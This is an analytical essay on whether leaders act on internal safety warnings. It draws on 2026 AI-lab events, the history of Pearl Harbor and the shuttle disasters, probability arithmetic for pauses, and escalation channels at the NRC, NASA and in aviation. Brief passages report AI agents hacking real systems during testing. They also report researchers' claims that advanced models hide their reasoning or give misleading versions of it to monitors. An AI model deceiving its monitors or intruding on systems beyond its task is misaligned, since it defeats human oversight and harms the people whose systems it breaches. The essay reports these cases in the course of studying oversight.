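Jacob Coxon made his warning public when he left Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. His resignation letter, posted on X, drew more than 100 million views within days and united three senators with very different views on AI behind one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Other lawmakers also called for new rules (Reuters, *'AI could kill all humans'*, 2026). The speaker of New York's city council later invited him to testify alongside representatives of the companies (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

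On 12 September, Amodei and Altman both called for slower development. Amodei warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet within as little as six months (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, even if it reduced their growth, according to Berkowitz (*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026).

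Coxon's letter more likely affected when the chief executives spoke, and how many people listened, than what they believed. They spoke within days of it, but Amodei had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and Altman had talked about pacing then too. Amodei was also already saying in public that AI might escape human control. In Congress, however, a resignation achieved within days what years of hearings had not.

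The calls to slow down were also vague about what would follow. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) describes how far the companies would go in limiting themselves as unclear. The headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) also includes the words "putting it into practice is harder".

### What made OpenAI stop

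OpenAI did halt expensive work that summer. On 20 July it blocked the cybersecurity test from running anywhere in the company. On 23 July it reported shutting down all work with the family of internal models involved, although it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model that had driven the intrusion and models derived from it. A month later it was still pausing some work and delaying the release of its next model, Astra, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026).

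So OpenAI's leaders could act within days once they were convinced. The two employees' emails had not convinced them, and the June alert had not led anyone to stop a test. This time, the agents had harmed another company, which had already announced the break-in. Goldman's managers had likewise reacted to losses they had already taken.

OpenAI's safety policy might have required a pause anyway. Several outside experts thought the breach may have crossed the policy's highest risk level, "critical", at which the company had pledged to stop development until it had better controls. At the end of July, Nolan reported that OpenAI had not confirmed whether the breach reached that level, so it is unclear whether the pause was required or voluntary. This matters for the next warning because staff who can invoke a rule don't have to argue for a pause each time.

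### Employees who call executives "out of touch"

By November the gap between leaders' public statements and their employees' views seemed wide. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. These sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Several employees of frontier developers felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared they would choose profits over safety.

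An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. The spokesperson cited delays to a recent model's pre-training to allow for more security. This is the clearest case at Anthropic of safety work delaying a project, but the company did not say whether a staff warning had prompted the delays.

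Executives who call for a slowdown may seem out of touch with the danger because they have accepted the general warning but rejected specific ones. A chief executive gives up little by agreeing that AI could escape human control, particularly if the proposed remedy is an international agreement. Delaying next week's test would set the company back immediately. The request for a delay also often comes from someone whose job is to worry about risks, which makes the alarm less informative, as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

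The employees' two complaints also point to different failures. If executives are out of touch, the warnings are failing at the fourth step, and meetings with the researchers who ran the tests might help. Such meetings would achieve little if executives understand the risk but prefer the profits, because the warnings would then be failing at the fifth step.

A third possibility, more favourable to the executives, is that the employees disagree with each other. Some of Mills's sources believed researchers could solve the problem of controlling the models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones entirely. Whatever an executive decides, some well-informed employees will think a warning went unheeded.

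Employees can only escalate behaviour they detect, and detecting it may be getting harder too. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

### How much is known about the other companies?

OpenAI looks worst in this comparison partly because much more about it is public. It published an account, with dates, of the signals it missed, and few warnings at its competitors have left a similar public record.

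| Company | Concerns that staff are known to have raised | What leaders are known to have done | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two emails on monitoring, the signs seen in May and June, the dismissed researchers' letter | Put the schedule first, then halted work after the breach | Who received the May warning, and the policies behind the dismissals |
| Anthropic | Coxon's resignation letter, unnamed employees' fears about internal models | Called for a slowdown and delayed one model's pre-training | A specific internal warning that outsiders can follow from start to finish |
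| Google DeepMind | Signatures on two open letters | Senior staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* | Nearly everything that happened inside |
| Meta | Signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* | The chief scientist signed it | Nearly everything that happened inside |

Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. These incidents suggest that there was something to warn about, but not whether anyone had done so. At Anthropic, METR's assessor, not an employee, brought to light the best-documented weakness in monitoring, a single setting that hid an agent's traffic.

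There is little evidence about Google DeepMind, and some of it is old. In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of DeepMind and OpenAI asked for protection from retaliation and complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). The letter is evidence that some staff felt unable to speak publicly, but it is much weaker evidence of whether DeepMind's leaders listened to them in private.

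When no warnings from a company's staff become public, its channels could be working so well that nobody needs to go to a reporter. Its staff could also be more afraid, or the company could have had no embarrassing incident to investigate. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, so it can't be used to rank the four companies.

### What unnamed sources can establish

Much of this evidence comes from people who have not been publicly named, but it still has some value. Reporters usually know who their sources are and can check where they work, and an employee who has just watched three colleagues lose their jobs has a good reason to stay anonymous.

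The two main reports rest on different evidence. The Times reporters saw the employees' messages, which is good evidence that the two employees raised a concern. The claim that no new security measures followed comes from the workers themselves. Whoever passes on emails chooses which ones to share, so reporters might never see a later message in which an executive agreed to part of the request.

Mills relied mostly on what people said. When more than two dozen of them describe similar fears, it is safe to conclude that the fears are real and that more than a handful of people share them, but not that most employees do. If the two companies had 8,000 employees between them, two dozen would be 0.3 percent, and some of the sources did not work at either company. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter, and several of the sources may have been describing the same meeting.

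It is also unclear whether the employees who find executives out of touch ever told those executives what worried them. Most of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed had at some point kept an important concern from their superiors. If the same is true at AI companies, some executives may be out of touch because staff who shared their concerns with Axios never raised them with the executives.

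Company statements need similar caution. OpenAI's spokesperson and the unnamed employees both have interests to protect, and neither has published the underlying documents. The public learned what Merck's scientists had written to each other about Vioxx only through lawsuits. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

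## How can leaders tell which warnings to act on?

Leaders accused of ignoring a warning often reply, with some justification, that they receive hundreds and nearly all are false alarms. The OpenAI staff who let a test continue in June 2026 saw an alert about hacking during a test of hacking, and Credit Suisse's committees saw Archegos on a long list of clients. A leader who halted work for every concern would get little done. But a warning that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on, and leaders can use simple arithmetic to work out when.

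### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

When Japan attacked the US fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, American intelligence could already read top-secret Japanese codes. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) examined how a country with so many warnings could be so unprepared. She distinguished signals, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, the much larger body of irrelevant or misleading evidence.

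Some reports suggested Pearl Harbor as a target, but others suggested Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. Earlier signs of an attack had come to nothing, which lowered America's guard. Planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) modelled an analyst who must repeatedly choose between alerting a leader and waiting for more evidence. In the model, every alert carries a penalty, even a correct one, and a warning that arrives too late for the leader to respond counts as a miss. When they applied the model to 1941, they found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence was quite informative, but analysts misread it at the time. Any particular attack was fairly unlikely, but the stakes were so high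 that knowing even a low probability could have helped decision-makers.

Dahl (2013), in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, disagrees that the United States had enough intelligence before Pearl Harbor and misunderstood it. According to a review from Air University Press, Dahl blames both a lack of specific, tactical information and leaders' poor response to what they had. Six months later, before the Battle of Midway, intelligence staff supplied details of Japan's plans and commanders believed them. If Dahl is right, an engineer with a vague worry needs a test that makes it specific more than a better listener, though such a test is hard to devise when the worry is about an unlikely disaster.

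### Why the danger looks obvious afterwards

Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, as he recalls in *Hindsight bias*. In experiments he published in 1975, reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), he gave students a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence giving a different outcome. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

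| Ending | Estimate by students told no ending | Estimate by students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Across all the events he used, learning an ending raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave the fact that British officers learned caution after early defeats an average relevance rating of 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.11 among students who thought the Gurkhas had won. A memo about a rubber seal can also seem more important once the seal has failed.

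Asking people to ignore the ending hardly helped. Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as if they did not know it, but they still rated the ending they had read as 9.2 points more likely than people who had not read it did. When another 94 students guessed how people who did not know the ending had answered, the difference was 8.7 points. Members of an inquiry face much the same task when they ask what a manager should have seen.

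Later studies give mixed support. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a replication database entry, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures. Blank and colleagues, whom Rubin quotes, wrote in 2026 that researchers had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. So nobody can correct an inquiry's view of how obvious a danger was by simply subtracting ten points. Records written before the outcome, such as Boisjoly's memo or Scolnick's emails, are safer to rely on.

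Outcome bias is the separate error of judging a decision by its result even when one knows everything the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose heart surgery that kills 8 percent of patients. The decision scored 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Seven of the eight students asked said the outcome should not matter, but those seven showed the bias too. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found a larger effect.

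People may suspect that a physician whose patient died had missed something, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles, where there was nothing to miss. In one, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

Executives who overrule a warning will therefore tend to look wise if no accident follows, while those who pause and find nothing will look timid. The outcome is still some evidence of whether a decision was good when outsiders do not know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey accept that, without other information, a shuttle accident is a reasonable sign of a bad decision.

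### The warnings nobody investigates

Governments rarely set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well, as Baron and Hershey point out. Judging how much Boisjoly's warning should have worried a sensible manager would require knowing how often engineers had objected just as strongly before the 133 shuttle flights that returned safely. Studying only disasters leaves out those objections and makes warnings look more reliable than they are. Thiokol's O-ring chart also left out the flights that went well, but in that case the omission hid the danger.

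A fair study would choose projects before anyone knew how they would end and collect the warnings as people wrote them at the time. Readers who did not know the outcomes would grade each warning for seriousness and evidence. After the grading, the researchers would count how many serious warnings came before a disaster, how many came before a success, and how many disasters had no warning.

Even that count could mislead, because a warning that leads to a repair prevents the disaster and then looks like a false alarm. The researchers would have to find out whether the danger had been real, which might be impossible for a project that stopped early.

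Some historians have partly addressed this question. *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1965) compares the weeks before Pearl Harbor with those before the Cuban missile crisis. Dahl compares successes with failures and lists unsuccessful plots against American targets between 1987 and 2012. Because all these plots were real, the list cannot show how often equally precise warnings turned out to be false.

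### When a probably false alarm is worth a pause

Suppose a company's staff raise 1,000 concerns a year, of which 2 are real dangers. Reviewers flag 90 percent of the real dangers and 5 percent of the rest. On average they flag about 52 concerns, 1.8 of them real dangers and 49.9 false alarms, so a flagged concern has a 3.5 percent chance of being a real danger.

Because reviewers flag 90 percent of real dangers, investigators would find a flag after nine disasters out of ten and conclude that the company had clear warning. They would probably never look at the fifty flags that came to nothing.

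Now suppose a pause costs $100 million and, if the danger is real, averts a $10 billion loss. Pausing is worthwhile when the probability of real danger is above 1 percent ($100 million divided by $10 billion). At 3.5 percent, the company should pause for every flag, even though most flags come to nothing. Each year it would spend about $5.2 billion on 52 pauses, about 50 of which would find nothing, and avert an average of $18 billion in losses.

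A second review can make the decision much easier. Reviewers flag 90 percent of real dangers and 5 percent of harmless concerns, so each independent flag multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 18. Those odds start at 2 to 998, rise to 36 to 998 after one flag, and reach 648 to 998 after two, which is a probability of 39 percent.

| What the leader knows | Probability that the danger is real | Does a pause pay? |
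|---|---|---|
| Someone has raised a concern | 0.2% | No |
| One review flagged it | 3.5% | Yes |
| One review flagged it, and an independent one cleared it | 0.4% | No |
| Two independent reviews flagged it | 39% | Yes |
| Two reviews flagged it, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 6% | Yes |
| Two reviews flagged it, but the second always agrees with the first | 3.5% | Yes |

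If the company pauses only after two independent flags, it avoids about 48 pauses a year and saves $4.8 billion. It also misses an extra 0.18 real dangers a year, which costs $1.8 billion on average. The second review is therefore worthwhile if all 52 reviews together cost less than the difference, about $3 billion.

The last two rows show why independence matters. Two teams that use the same test data or answer to the same manager may make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is weak evidence. A shared blind spot is more dangerous when both reviewers clear a concern. If their errors are independent, they both miss a real danger 1 percent of the time, which at this company means once in 50 years. With the same blind spot, they both miss it 10 percent of the time, or once in five years, even if everyone follows the procedure.

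The least reliable number in the example is the 2 in 1,000, because no company knows how many of its staff's concerns are real. If the true figure is 2 in 10,000, a single flag raises the probability that a concern is real to only 0.36 percent, and pausing on it loses money. Two independent flags would raise the probability to about 6 percent, which would still justify a pause.

### When nobody can price the loss

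The break-even probability falls as the loss grows, to 0.01 percent for a loss of $1 trillion. At the imaginary company, even the concerns that reviewers did not flag have a 0.02 percent chance of being real, so by the same arithmetic the company should pause 1,000 times a year, at a cost of $100 billion. Many people would refuse to put any price on human extinction, and under the formula the company would then have to stop for every concern about it.

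Before any particular warning arrives, leaders can set the highest probability of catastrophe they will accept, as the Pentagon did for nuclear weapons accidents in 1968. The limit will be somewhat arbitrary, but nobody will be able to adjust it the night before a launch.

Leaders can also use the calculation to work out what value a refusal to act places on the loss. A chief executive who refuses to spend $100 million on a 3.5 percent risk is treating the loss as worth less than $2.9 billion. If the loss is a thousand lives, that is less than $2.9 million per life. The chief executive may have good reasons for refusing, such as doubting that a pause would remove the danger, but should have to state them.

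### Who should have to prove what?

At both NASA and Merck, the people who suspected danger had to prove it. That matters most when nobody can prove anything, which is common with tail risks. If a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 percent, an engineer who can show a 5 percent chance has shown enough to justify one, even though the project will probably be fine. Anyone who wants to continue should have to show that the risk is below 1 percent.

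There is a good argument against always putting the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. Nobody can prove that a new technology is safe in every respect, so requiring such proof would let any objector block it. When the technology is a medicine, delay also harms the patients who need it.

A sensible compromise is to divide the burden of proof between the objector and the project's leaders. The objector should have to describe a specific way the harm could happen and a way to test it. That should be enough to justify a check, but not a long halt. The leaders should then have to show that the risk is within a limit they set beforehand. This rule would have got Rodney Rocha the pictures of Columbia he asked for, because his team had film of the foam hitting the wing.

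AI developers have hardly begun to settle which warnings to act on. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Axios notes that inside a lab such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. Uncertainty does not help the developer's case, because someone who cannot tell whether a risk is 1 percent or 20 percent has not shown that it is below 1 percent. But a general forecast does not identify anything to test, so it is a better argument for strict standards across the industry than for stopping a particular model.

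### Cheap checks and tired listeners

A check that takes a few hours or a few thousand dollars is usually the best first response to a warning, provided that some result would change the decision. Students in a study by Baron and Hershey overlooked this condition. They read about a woman with a 5 percent chance of cancer, whose physician would treat her at once only if the chance reached 20 percent. An X-ray would detect 80 percent of cancers but give a false alarm in 20 percent of healthy patients. A positive result would raise her chance to only 17 percent, so no result could lead to treatment. The students still rated physicians who ordered the X-ray far above those who did not. Companies can make the same mistake by commissioning a review when no finding would stop the project.

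The check also has to finish in time. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, waiting for better evidence makes sense only while there is still time to respond. Pictures of Columbia's wing would have been most useful in the first days of the flight, when a rescue was still possible.

Cheap checks also help prevent alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to alarms because so many have been false. Leaders at the imaginary company get about 28 false alarms for every real one, and reviewers who fear blame for missing something could easily make this worse. If they began to flag 95 percent of real dangers and 20 percent of other concerns, they would raise about 200 flags a year, each with a 0.9 percent chance of being real. They would catch slightly more dangers, but pausing for a single flag would no longer be worthwhile, and leaders would be right to give each one less attention.

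The hurricane study that Dillon cites suggests that false alarms do not always have this effect, but one false alarm about a hurricane is very different from fifty unnecessary pauses a year. A company can reduce the strain by answering most concerns with a quick test and telling whoever raised them the result.

### How reliable are experts' low probabilities?

All these calculations need a probability, and for a disaster that has never happened, that probability has to come from expert judgement. Such judgements are hard to test, for the same reason that ten quiet years could not settle the argument at the chemical plant. If an expert gave 100 unrelated events a 1 percent chance each and none happened, the true chance of each could easily be 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

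The evidence is not very reassuring. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various outcomes were. Too many of the events they called extremely unlikely or impossible happened. Afterwards, they remembered giving those events higher probabilities than they really had, so they would have learned little from the mistake.

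The largest recent test is a 2022 tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) made predictions about threats to humanity. Thirty-eight of the questions now have answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

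The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule of always predicting no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. That rule would also have scored well on the shuttle's first 24 flights, but it would have missed the loss of Challenger on the 25th.

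Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk, so forecasters' records give leaders little help in deciding whose long-term warnings to trust. Longterm Wiki gives the median estimate of human extinction from AI by 2100 as 3 percent among experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, and says that debate hardly narrowed the gap. If the break-even probability were 1 percent, the experts' estimate would justify acting and the superforecasters' would not.

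Structured methods are meant to remove some avoidable errors from expert estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts first make estimates alone and then discuss them as a group. Each expert gives a range as well as a best guess to reduce overconfidence, and superforecasters question the reasoning. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends treating the estimates as degrees of belief and updating them as new test results arrive. It also warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure. This is a particular danger for anyone asked about AI in the months after the Hugging Face breach.

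*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a method of this kind, called a Delphi study. In late 2025, 272 experts anonymously rated 24 AI risks over three rounds and saw one another's reasons between rounds. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts thought that, if nobody took extra precautions, 18 of the risks would each have at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Their estimate for dangerous capabilities was 21.5 percent (confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4 percent).

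That interval shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion, and the true risk could easily lie outside it. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. If the 18 risks were independent, the estimates would imply at least an 85 percent chance of a catastrophe within five years, which few of the experts may have intended. But the categories overlap a good deal, so one disaster could count under several. The threshold also treats a very large financial loss and a million deaths as equally severe.

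Some researchers are replacing the expert panel with language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports that AI agents gave accurate and well-calibrated estimates on three benchmarks and in repeats of three expert studies. These panels are cheap and can update their estimates as new evidence arrives. But copies of one model probably make the same mistakes, so their agreement may add little to a single estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, still lists calibration against real outcomes as unresolved. It adds that groups of human experts differ so much that even the standard for judging the models is uncertain.

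For an unprecedented disaster, then, an expert's estimate of "one in a thousand" could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. An error that large may not matter if the estimate is far enough from the leader's limit. If the panel's 21.5 percent is ten times too high, the risk is still about 2 percent, and a leader with a 1 percent limit should act. If the estimate is 0.5 percent, the same leader should pay for a better test, because the true risk could be above or below the limit.

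## Which internal channels get a concern to the top?

Many organisations have set up escalation channels for concerns that might not reach leaders through the normal chain of command. The oldest channels, in nuclear regulation, spaceflight and aviation, have run long enough to have a track record. Most of those at AI companies are no more than a few years old, and California has only recently begun to regulate such channels.

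### How does a nuclear regulator answer its own dissenters?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's nuclear power plants. An NRC employee who objects to a draft can refuse to endorse it, which the agency calls a non-concurrence. Once the agency has settled its position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion.

The employee writes down what is wrong with the agency's position and what could happen if nobody changes it. A senior manager then appoints a panel, usually of three people who did not work on the decision, and the employee can suggest candidates for one seat. The panel reports to the manager, who decides and explains the decision in writing. An employee who still disagrees can appeal, usually to the agency's most senior career official. Under the NRC (2004) rules, the agency had 120 days to decide, with extensions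 for complex cases.

A decision can take much longer. On 6 October 2008, according to papers that the NRC later released, an employee challenged how the agency was closing a long-running safety question, whether debris from a burst pipe could clog the strainers that feed a reactor's emergency cooling pumps. In *Ad Hoc Review Panel* (2008), Leeds, the head of the reactor office, named three reviewers on 4 November. They reported the following March, and Leeds decided on 27 May, 233 days after the filing. Other NRC papers show that the case was under appeal by July. Leeds's office regulated the reactors in question, so the manager who made the first decision had a stake in the answer.

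A slow answer can be useless even if it is right. At the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with only one. Lochbaum (2017) reports in *NRC's Decision Making* that the NRC approved the owner's requests to extend the limit to 21 days and then to 62, and that staff filed differing professional opinions against the approval. A 120-day review of those opinions would have ended about two months after the reactor stopped relying on a single generator. The 2004 rules let the agency's leaders act at once on a filing, but only if they agreed that it had immediate safety significance. The NRC has since introduced a process for resolving some cases quickly (NRC, 2023).

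Dissenters often lose. Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued in 2013 that its reactors should not run until the owner had shown they could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. A panel disagreed with him, and the NRC rejected his appeal in 2014. His loss alone doesn't show that the channel failed, because senior people received his concern and had to give reasons for their answer. The NRC (2014) also publishes summaries of its decisions and will release the main records if the dissenter asks, so outsiders can check whether the reasons were good. It believes no similar agency does this.

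The staff do not fully trust the process. Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* gives figures from a 2015 survey of NRC employees:

| Statement | Share of staff |
|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up at the NRC | 77% |
| I can raise any concern without fear of retaliation | 68% |
| People can take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 64% |
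| I have heard of someone in the past year who met a negative reaction after raising a differing view | 20% |

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194* describes another survey, in which nearly a fifth of staff expected filing to harm their careers, although a slight majority thought the programme was effective. The agency's rules forbid retaliation, but evidently that does not remove the fear of it.

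It is harder to find out what happens to people who file. Utility Dive reports that everyone who answered a 2016 survey of dissenters felt excluded from work and passed over for promotion. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, which is often critical of the NRC, warns that only one person may have answered. The NRC was pleased with the results of an earlier survey of dissenters, but it asked only the 12 who still worked there, which left out anyone who had quit in disgust.

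Delay is the most persistent complaint. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* criticised it in 2000, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* still recommended faster answers in 2025. The 2025 report also proposes "off-ramps" to settle disputes without escalation. These could save months on a minor disagreement, but an informal settlement may leave nothing in writing for the next manager who faces the same question.

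### NASA's second chain of command

The NRC's process begins after the agency has taken a position, while NASA's independent technical authority is meant to work before that point. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia recommended creating this authority in 2003 because the managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule and budget could also waive its technical requirements, much as Lawrence Mulloy had waived the O-ring constraint before the Challenger accident.

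NASA now has separate lines of authority for engineering, safety, and crew health. Officials in these lines work alongside a programme but do not report to its manager. The manager needs their agreement to depart from the requirements they oversee. If they refuse, the dispute goes up both chains of command until it reaches someone in charge of both.

The first big test came in June 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recorded that they were "no go" for the next launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off one part of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor did not fight the decision because the crew could take refuge on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

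The safe return is weak evidence that Griffin was right. But unlike the officials who launched Challenger, Griffin knew who objected and why, and took public responsibility for going ahead.

A separate chain does not make people willing to use it. NASA had the same structure when it prepared Starliner's crewed flight, and some staff still told investigators that leaders were dismissive of dissent. The independent officials also attend the same meetings and face the same schedule pressure as everyone else.

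### Telling someone who cannot punish you

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but nobody told TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by asking pilots and air traffic controllers to report such incidents. Many were reluctant to admit errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA could analyse them but had no power to punish anyone.

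Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can tell NASA what went wrong through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. At least two analysts read each report and may call the reporter for details. NASA then removes the name and anything else that could identify the reporter, and keeps the rest in a public database. If the hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

Reporters also get something in return. The FAA may not use the reports as evidence against them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it will still waive the penalty when four conditions hold:

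- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The person has not broken the FAA's rules in the past five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days.

The immunity is limited, because the FAA can still record the violation. But it gives a pilot who has just made a mistake a selfish reason to report it to NASA within days, while the details are fresh.

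NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The number of reports shows that people trust the system, but not how many crashes it has prevented, since flying became safer for many other reasons over the same half-century. Because reporting is voluntary, nobody can use the database to calculate how often a particular error happens.

The design would need some changes to work for AI developers. Thousands of pilots fly the same approach, so a report without a name could have come from any of them. If only six people know about a test of an unreleased model, their employer may be able to guess who described it. Pilots also mostly report their own mistakes, while an engineer with a warning is often accusing the boss. The clearest benefit would be spreading warnings between companies, which nobody did between United and TWA. OpenAI, Anthropic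 and Meta each discovered in 2026 that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

### Letters that nobody may edit

In the late 1980s the president of Sandia softened a letter about unsafe bombs before sending it, and military staff tried to keep one weapon out of a safety report to the US president. A later arrangement makes such an omission much harder. Each year the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia assess whether the nuclear weapons in their care are safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume explosive testing. The commander of the US nuclear forces makes a separate assessment.

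President Clinton started these assessments in 1995, and Congress made them a legal requirement in 2002. The directors send theirs to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense, who must forward them to the president "without change". The secretaries can add comments, but only alongside the originals. The president then sends everything to Congress. The law also requires each laboratory to use a "red team", a group of experts who try to find problems that the main assessment missed.

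The directors have to write every year, whether or not anything is wrong. A director with bad news therefore only has to answer a legally required question honestly, without having to decide to make trouble. That should help with the reluctance that Rosen and Tesser found, though nobody has tested this on laboratory directors.

The directors have always advised that a nuclear test is unnecessary, so no president has had to act on a letter with the opposite advice, and we don't know how well the system would handle one. The directors also depend on the Department of Energy for their budgets. The protection starts with the director's signature, but an engineer's concern may have to pass through several managers before it gets into the letter.

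### What do studies of hotlines and whistleblowers show?

There have been too few disasters to compare individual channels statistically, but researchers have compared large numbers of companies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, uses more than a million reports from about a thousand publicly traded US companies. The records came from NAVEX, which runs hotlines for other businesses.

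Stubben and Welch found that companies whose internal hotlines were used more had less legal trouble. When a company's hotline use was one standard deviation higher, it had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 percent less to settle them. Low use may mean that employees have given up on the hotline.

But the hotline may not have caused the difference. A company whose managers listen will probably get more reports and also treat people better, so it would face fewer lawsuits even without a hotline. Most hotline reports concern personnel matters such as harassment, and lawsuits are a poor proxy for catastrophes. The study is stronger evidence that a lack of reports is a bad sign than that buying a hotline would help.

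*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, more than auditors (10 percent) or the US securities regulator (7 percent). Among the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they were fired, resigned under duress, or had their responsibilities changed significantly.

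The sample behind that figure excludes concerns that a company quietly fixed and employees who stayed anonymous. The study also relies on what the whistleblowers alleged and has no comparison group of similar employees who kept quiet. So the figure does not mean that someone who speaks to a manager has an 82 percent chance of losing their job. But an employee deciding whether to speak has probably heard of these cases and not of the concerns that were quietly fixed.

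Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. People who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers, and the government pays for much of the country's healthcare. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Healthcare differs from those industries in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. This kind of reward would also be hard to offer for warnings about a disaster that did not happen, because there would be no recovered money to share.

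### From exit agreements to a legal channel

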